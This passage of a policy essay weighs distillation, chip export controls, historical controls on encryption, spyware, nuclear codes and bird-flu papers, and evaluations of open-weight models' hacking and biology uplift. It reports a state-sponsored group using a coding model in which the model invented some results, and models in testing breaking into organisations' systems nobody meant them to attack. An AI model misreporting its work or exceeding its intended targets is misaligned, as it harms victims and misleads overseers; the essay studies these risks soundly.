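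Tian is right that distillation is a standard technique, as both Anthropic and the American agencies accept, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment details. The agencies' word "core" is harder to defend, because a count of exchanges measures a company's effort, not how much its model improved. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 but nowhere near all of it.

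Nobody has a reliable way to stop unauthorised distillation. Anthropic bans accounts, blocks suspicious requests and sometimes asks users to prove their identity, and the American agencies suggest subtly worsening the answers that suspected distillers receive. The resellers who supply the fake accounts also serve many ordinary users in countries where Claude is unavailable, so they would still have customers even if every laboratory stopped distilling. This is why Uren (2026) is pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that, as of June 2026, American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

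### Independent development

A rival can also train a comparable model from scratch, and the compute this takes falls every year. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to an eighth in two years, and a training run that had cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million even if chip prices stayed the same. Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3, which came out about a year after Kimi K2. That is consistent with Epoch AI's rate, which implies a 2.8-fold gain over twelve months.

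Published costs can make the barrier look lower than it is. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model covered only the final training run, priced at the rental cost of the chips, and left out staff and earlier experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it also omits the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

The savings apply to a fixed level of ability. At the frontier, developers spend them on larger training runs, so the leading model has become more expensive to build. A country short of chips can therefore stay behind the frontier for many years and still acquire each ability some time after the leaders do. A lasting lead may be enough for someone worried about military competition, but a chip shortage only delays access to a model that helps people make pathogens, and that model stays just as dangerous after the frontier has moved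 on.

### The record of chip export controls

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The US government banned sales of those chips to China a year later. In 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then allowed it again within months. In December 2025 President Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Smugglers have also supplied China with some restricted chips.

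The rules change so much that it is hard to say what strict controls would achieve. Amodei argued for strict controls in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, saying that China's own chip production is too limited for it to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation partly makes up for the shortage because it takes much less compute than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Huang disputes that China is short of compute.

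Anthropic also argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a company needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This is only partly convincing, because chip controls limit only the distiller's ability to train the student model. The teacher model's answers come from chips in American companies' data centres, so anyone who can get an account can collect them without having advanced chips of their own.

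Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips over the internet from data centres in third countries, which could buy them legally. "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that targets this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

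The rule is too new to have a track record, but one early sign suggests that it matters. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. Moonshot would have no reason to expect this if it already had all the compute it needed at home.

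### Estimates of the lag

The most detailed public estimate is for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, pairs an open-weight model with the closed model closest to it in hacking ability and compares their release dates. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. It also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

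The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects and uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in school exams. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, from the record of which models solved which tasks, so models tested on somewhat different tasks can be placed on one scale. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it succeeds about 91% of the time.

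Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one number. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison of countries is close to a comparison of open and closed models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6; DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 and 5 months |
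| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index, preliminary and unofficial, reported by thezvi | Kimi K3 with leading OpenAI and Anthropic models | 6 months |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, quoted by thezvi | Quality of Kimi K3's initial training | About 8 months |

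The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Open-weight models do better on short tasks than on long ones, where a single failure can end the attempt. Greenblatt's figure is the highest because he looks at initial training, which takes the most compute. Distillation mostly improves the later stages.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same, at 91.4% and 92.9%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Easy tests make the gap look small because every good model scores near the top. Public tests can also hide a gap, because a developer may have trained its model on the questions.

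Estimates based on release dates leave out the time a developer spends with a finished model before releasing it. They also measure the lag when an open-weight model has just come out, which is when the lag is smallest. A model that trails by six months on release trails by nine months three months later if nobody has released a better open-weight model. If every new model were six months behind on release, the average lag would be nine months with a release every six months and twelve months with one a year. Slower releases of the kind Moonshot AI reportedly fears would therefore lengthen the lag noticeably, unless other companies filled the gaps.

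The lag on hacking has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability when frontier models are improving faster.

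### What four to eight months would allow

The lag is most useful against software flaws. A company with early access to a closed model can find flaws in its own code, fix them and send out the fixes before attackers have an equally good tool. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), such a head start requires defenders to finish installing their protection before an adversary obtains an equivalent model by some other route and before the weights become public.

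If the time each side needs is random, with a constant chance of success per unit of time, the probability that the defenders finish first is:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the defenders' average time in years, λ is one divided by the adversary's, and τ is the time until anyone can download an equivalent model. Commey assumes rather than measures a λ of 0.95, so a well-resourced adversary needs a little over a year on average. With that value, lags of four and eight months give the following results.

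| Defenders' average time to deploy | Four-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 91% | 93% |
| Six months | 42% | 58% |
| Two years | 13% | 21% |

Doubling the lag makes almost no difference to defenders who need a month, and the longer lag is still too short for those who need two years. In both columns, faster deployment helps far more than a longer lag. Browser makers and cloud companies can update their products within days or weeks. Hospitals and factories often run equipment that they cannot switch off for an update or that the manufacturer no longer updates. If each generation of models took four to eight months to spread, an organisation that needs two years to replace such equipment would still be dealing with the first model's discoveries when the abilities of three to six further generations had become public.

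Attacks may also become cheaper once an ability reaches open-weight models. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of these models, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

Delaying a model's spread helps less against biological attacks. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Eight months might be long enough for companies that sell synthetic DNA to tighten their checks on customers, but not to develop a vaccine for an unknown virus and get it to most of the population.

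The delay also affects some groups more than others. Commey points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal, distil or buy a substitute, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software usually cannot. Restricting a model may therefore delay those defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers. It works best against opportunists, who have no other way to get the model's capabilities and would benefit fully from a public release. A developer that shares a closed model only with large companies keeps it from both opportunists and volunteers, so the value of the delay depends heavily on how many defenders get access while it lasts.

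## How did earlier controls on dangerous software and information turn out?

Export controls on software have a poor reputation. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that US agencies have imposed few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. Encryption is the usual example, because the United States abandoned most of its controls on it in 2000. But the US still licenses some nuclear simulation programs copy by copy. Attempts to control hacking tools and bird flu research had mixed results.

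### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War almost all its users were governments, and the United States classed it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that the State Department, which licensed munitions, had to approve each sale to each named customer and could refuse even if the buyer would go to another supplier. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, did consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

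The government lost control of the ideas first. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that a National Security Agency (NSA) employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped a committee studying the problem would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers.

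Products were much easier to control. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and it was expensive to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so many companies sold weak encryption, or none, to all their customers. The export rules thus kept encryption scarce inside the United States, even though no law limited it there.

In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits, or binary digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The US government's own standard for unclassified data used 56 bits, which would have taken the same computer

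2^(56 − 40) = 2^16 = 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years.

Encryption with 40-bit keys was too weak to protect a company's plans, but it was still a nuisance to intelligence agencies, which have a fraction of a second to decide whether an intercepted message is worth recording.

Free software made the limit harder to enforce. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and gave it away in 1991. Copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated him for over a year, but prosecutors never charged him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not try to stop it. A graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, was also challenging the controls in court.

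Officials tried several compromises. In 1993 they offered an 80-bit encryption system with built-in government access to messages, but hardly anyone adopted it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) moved most encryption to the dual-use list. In 1998 the government relaxed export controls on 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

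The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) stopped using key length to limit encryption exports. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, and could sell retail products to governments as well. Programmers could post free source code online if they told the bureau where it was. Under the rule, posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly making a prohibited export. Sales of more specialised products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained prohibited. Later that year, the bureau dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and several other partners.

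Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. Open-source software also undermined a policy designed for packaged products from identifiable companies. If a company exported an open-source program without encryption, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves. The American military also had reason to want looser rules. It was trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would lack strong encryption as long as companies could not export products that included it.

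They nevertheless conclude that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules, so they had little reason to overstate the policy's success. But they measure success by how little encryption people used. The controls helped the NSA listen to ordinary companies and to governments that bought their equipment, but were much less effective against the Soviet Union, which made its own ciphers.

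### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods and control them under their own laws. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", roughly, programs that get past a device's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies had been selling such spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

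The new entries covered products for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. This wording also covered much of defenders' work. A researcher who finds a security hole often has to write an exploit, a working demonstration of how to break in, before the manufacturer will take the problem seriously. Companies also hire specialists to attack their own networks with the same kinds of tools that criminals use.

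The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American proposal for putting the entries into effect, confirmed these fears. It expressly included network-testing products and unpublished research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused one for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about and that researchers most need to report. Under the deemed-export rule, an American might also have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign colleague in the same office.

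The proposal drew almost 300 comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language "overbroad" and "vague" and said it would damage American cyber-defence companies. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, over a hundred members of Congress asked the White House to intervene. The government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members for new wording.

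The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the changes that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2017. The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control", which fits the systems that spyware operators use better than the original wording. The technology entry exempts information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States also created a general exception that allows exports to most destinations without a licence. Exporters can't use it for most government buyers in listed countries, or if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. The rule doesn't cover publicly available software. The bureau estimated that 120 of 980 shipments in related categories in 2020 would have needed a licence under the rule.

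The United States took more than eight years to put the 2013 entries into effect. The final rule is narrow enough for researchers to work with, though Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber* calls it complex.

These controls have had some effect on the companies that prompted them. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. But a licensing rule cannot prevent abuse if the government is willing to approve the sale. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar list without being a member, approved sales of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

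### Nuclear codes and weapons data

American law protects nuclear weapons information much more strictly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" covers all information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. It includes programs that simulate exploding warheads, as well as results from the more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, which scientists use to check those programs.

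Nuclear secrecy has had other failures since the wartime espionage at Los Alamos. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. In 2000 a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information after copying weapons codes onto portable tapes. Investigators never found some of the tapes, but prosecutors did not show that he had given the codes to anyone. Still, no complete modern American weapons code is known to have become public.

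Unclassified nuclear technology comes under a separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 810. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) divides exports into those the energy secretary has authorised in advance for everyone and those that need specific permission. Exports of technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium need specific permission. According to the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, information already open to the public is exempt.

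One program under Part 810 is MCNP, which Los Alamos develops. It simulates particles such as neutrons one at a time, drawing the outcome of each collision at random from measured probabilities. With enough particles, it can estimate how much radiation gets through a wall or whether a quantity of uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Engineers use it to design shielding and keep storage rooms safe, but weapons designers need some of the same calculations.

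Only a centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee distributes MCNP. The centre describes its work in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), and a presentation with the same title (Valentine, 2024) sets out the conditions. Each licence covers one person, who may not pass the program on, and it lapses when that person leaves the organisation named on it. The centre checks the organisation against government blacklists and reviews the intended use and the applicant's citizenship. It also keeps records, which the FBI and other authorities have used in investigations.

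Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises most foreigners to request only the executable, a version that runs but is hard to modify. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Software Export Control Agreement* prohibits distribution to citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

The centre has distributed over 26,000 copies of MCNP since 2010, and its article puts the foreign share at over 27%, which would be about 7,000 copies. It seems certain that some copies have leaked, because researchers at Iranian universities have published many papers based on MCNP calculations, although the agreement bars Iranians from receiving the program. Anyone who cannot get a licence can use OpenMC, a free program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that does many of the same calculations.

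The control has lasted partly because few people have a reason to fight it. The centre distributes one or two thousand copies a year, mostly to universities, laboratories and companies that depend on good relations with nuclear regulators. Leaks also do limited damage, since a country with a pirated copy of MCNP still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb.

### The bird flu papers

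By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with American government funding then made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 gene with the virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic. The two teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

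In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended for the first time that journals leave out details of a study. It wanted them to print the general conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were willing to wait if the government found a way to share the full papers with scientists and health officials who needed them. The government never set up a workable system, partly because export and freedom-of-information laws complicated the effort.

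Opinion then moved towards publication. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured releasing both papers in full, so that health workers could watch for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In March the American board reviewed revised versions, which made clear that the Rotterdam virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

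The Dutch government had more power than the board, which could only advise. It told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal would count as exporting controlled technology under European dual-use rules. Fouchier objected that his work was basic science, which the rules exempt, but he applied for a licence and received it within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's employer later challenged the licence requirement. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving open whether such a paper needs a licence.

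The dispute delayed publication by about half a year. The results would have been hard to keep secret for much longer, since Fouchier had already described his at a conference and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The dispute had a more lasting effect on research funding. In March 2012 the American government began requiring its agencies to review such projects for risks, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some experiments of this kind. These measures could prevent the information from being produced, which is easier than suppressing a finished paper that scientists want to publish.

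### Conditions for control

The table compares the cases on four conditions that make control easier or harder. It also includes two kinds of closed AI model, those already sold widely and unreleased frontier models.

| Case | Holders | Already public | Commercial demand | Useful without scarce equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the late 1990s | Millions | Yes | Very high | Yes |
| Intrusion tools | Many companies and researchers | Partly | Moderate | Yes |
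| MCNP | Thousands of licensed users | Methods yes, code officially no | Low | Yes for safety work, no for a bomb |
| Weapons codes and data | Cleared staff | Mostly no | Almost none | No |
| H5N1 papers | Two teams, reviewers and colleagues | Partly | Almost none | No, they require a laboratory and skilled staff |
| Widely sold closed model | One company has the weights, millions have access | Weights no, similar abilities often | Very high | Yes, through the developer's service |
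| Unreleased frontier model | Some of one company's staff | Weights no, many methods yes | High once on sale | Partly, it needs a cluster that people can rent |

Software controls therefore do not always fail, since the government still controls the distribution of weapons codes and MCNP decades later. The difference between digital and physical goods is also less basic than Sherman's comparison suggests. The historians John Krige and Mario Daniels, whose book is the subject of ISSF's *Roundtable XXIV 8*, argue that export controls have always been mainly about knowledge. But no control in these cases held for long against software that was public, in great demand and usable on an ordinary computer. The nuclear examples are weak evidence that a control could survive those conditions, because the nuclear controls were never tested under them.

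The H5N1 papers had few holders and no commercial market, and using them required a laboratory, but journals still published them in full. The researchers and journals wanted to publish, whereas the government owns the weapons codes and wants to keep them secret. The holder's interests therefore matter as much as the four conditions in the table.

A company with an unreleased frontier model falls between these two positions. It wants to keep the weights secret for commercial reasons, so it has reason to guard them even without a government requirement. But it also wants to recover its costs by selling access, as software companies did in the 1990s, and will resist a rule that prevents this.

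In other respects, an unreleased model is a fairly promising candidate for control. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that a few companies in two countries make the most capable models, and that those countries have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. The government would have few companies to supervise. A thief would need chips to run a stolen model, but renting chips is far easier than obtaining plutonium.

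The methods are also harder to contain than the weights. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is too little to detect reliably. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power. A government could therefore hope to keep a particular model secret until rivals built their own, but it could not expect the decades of secrecy it got for weapons codes.

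A widely sold model has more in common with encryption in the late 1990s. Customers depend on it, competitors offer similar abilities, and foreign buyers can go elsewhere. Its developer can still cut off access, which nobody could do with PGP. When the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company shut them down for everyone because it could not screen users by nationality. Encryption controls also affected Americans, who got weaker products because companies did not want to make two versions. The government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models within three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that it was difficult to sustain because comparable models were available elsewhere.

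Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints when a model's weights are already public.

The intrusion-software dispute also shows how such a rule could be too broad. A law requiring a licence for any model able to find security holes would cover the models that defenders use to fix them. Wassenaar members solved the equivalent problem by exempting certain purposes. Only a company that keeps its model closed can apply such an exemption, at least roughly, by checking who its customers are and what they ask for.

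## Are models dangerous enough to be treated like weapons?

The open-weight model Kimi K3 has completed a break-in of a simulated company network without human help, though in only one of ten attempts. In 2026, models being tested also got into the computer systems of real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. There is less evidence that models help people make biological weapons, partly because laboratory work takes practical skill that written advice does not supply. How much this should count against releasing a particular model depends on what people could already do without it.

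### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A model adds almost no danger by listing the symptoms of anthrax, since medical websites already do. Even a very capable model adds little if people can already download others just as good.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, with other open-weight models. The company calls a risk "Limited" if Beam neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor enlarges the threat relative to those models. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about pathogens that could serve as weapons, Beam answered 61% of the questions correctly, the best result among 13 open-weight models. The median expert scored below 31% on questions from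 their own field. But four other models came within one percentage point of Beam, so publishing it added hardly any such knowledge to what people could already download. Partly for this reason, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as Limited.

Someone who asked only how much Beam knows might have reached the opposite conclusion. Marginal risk is the right measure for one company's decision, because keeping Beam private would not have withdrawn the other four models. It is a poor measure of how dangerous models have become, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every release added 5% to the risk and reviewers treated 5% as negligible, then after 20 releases the risk would be

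1.05^20 ≈ 2.65 times

what it was at the start, although no single release had failed the test.

Under weapons law, a company cannot justify a new sarin plant by pointing out that another one exists, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the other plant too. A regulator with authority over every AI developer could likewise compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date. A single government lacks that authority over models that foreign companies have already published, so it has to compare each new model with whatever is available at the time.

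### Hacking

The British and American institutes AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, while it was still available only as a hosted service. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before Moonshot AI's promised deadline for publishing the weights.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and the model must write a working attack. The 41 flaws are all recent, and a model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on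 any task, while the best closed models reached it on 20 on average.

The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI also used to estimate the lag of open-weight models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

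Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. One success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the scores overstate how much those models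 would help ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The marginal risk of publishing Kimi K3 therefore depends on the comparison.

| Compared with | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|
| Conventional hacking tools | It can choose and carry out a long series of steps by itself |
| GLM-5.2 | Six more steps on average in the simulated attack, and a higher ExploitBench score |
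| The best closed models with safeguards on | Less skill, but nobody can refuse a user's requests or close the account |

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski say such campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

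Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and biological misuse. Nobody can see how open-weight models are used in the same way, so public reports probably understate how often attackers use them.

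Kimi K3's abilities are closer to a burglar's tools than to a weapon of mass destruction. Most organisations can protect themselves against it by installing updates and watching their networks, and many victims could restore their systems. But an attack on a hospital or power grid could still kill people. The comparison with weapons is stronger for the closed models that could take over the browser engine in about half of the tasks, but their developers can still restrict who uses them.

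### Biology on a computer

Models have outperformed most specialists on biology tests for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the researchers behind a large laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. When Reflection AI tested Kimi K3 in November 2026, the model came first among 13 open-weight models on two broad tests of biological knowledge. These tests measure what a model can answer, which may be more than its user can put into practice.

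Models do help users greatly with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on biosecurity-relevant tasks that involved no physical work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

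### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus not known to cause disease.

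In a study by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with models finished the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so models made no detectable difference to the main result. They seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% kept human cells growing, against 55.3% in the other group. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

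The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the full sequence. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, but so few people did that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, by Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 might have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's results are consistent with a doubling on a typical laboratory task but make a tripling unlikely, although Anthropic may have measured different tasks.

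The participants' records suggest why high test scores led to so little success. Models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use, and novices have trouble recognising such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. Keeping a culture free of contamination, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

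An attacker would also have to do things that the trial left out. The participants were given an equipped and stocked laboratory, so they did not have to buy anything or set one up. Some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones, and they did not have to combine the separate steps into one project.

A user's clumsiness may matter less in future if machines take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model write instructions for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. In three experiments, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Assembling DNA is one routine step, and it still requires the robot and the materials.

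People with training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about people with basic university-level training in biology. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that future trials should concentrate on experts, because they will reach dangerous abilities first. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise with 33 biologists who had doctoral-level training. Those with a model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The exercise tested only planning, so it does not measure how much a model would help the same biologists in a laboratory.

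Reflection AI's own human trial is less informative than its conclusion suggests. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi K3 group scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But everyone in the trial used a model, so there was no baseline for measuring how much the models helped. The average is also the wrong measure when the worry is a rare success, so the person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the seventeen who scored zero.

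No trial has shown that a published model enables a novice to make a biological weapon. But the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved since then.

### Models that act

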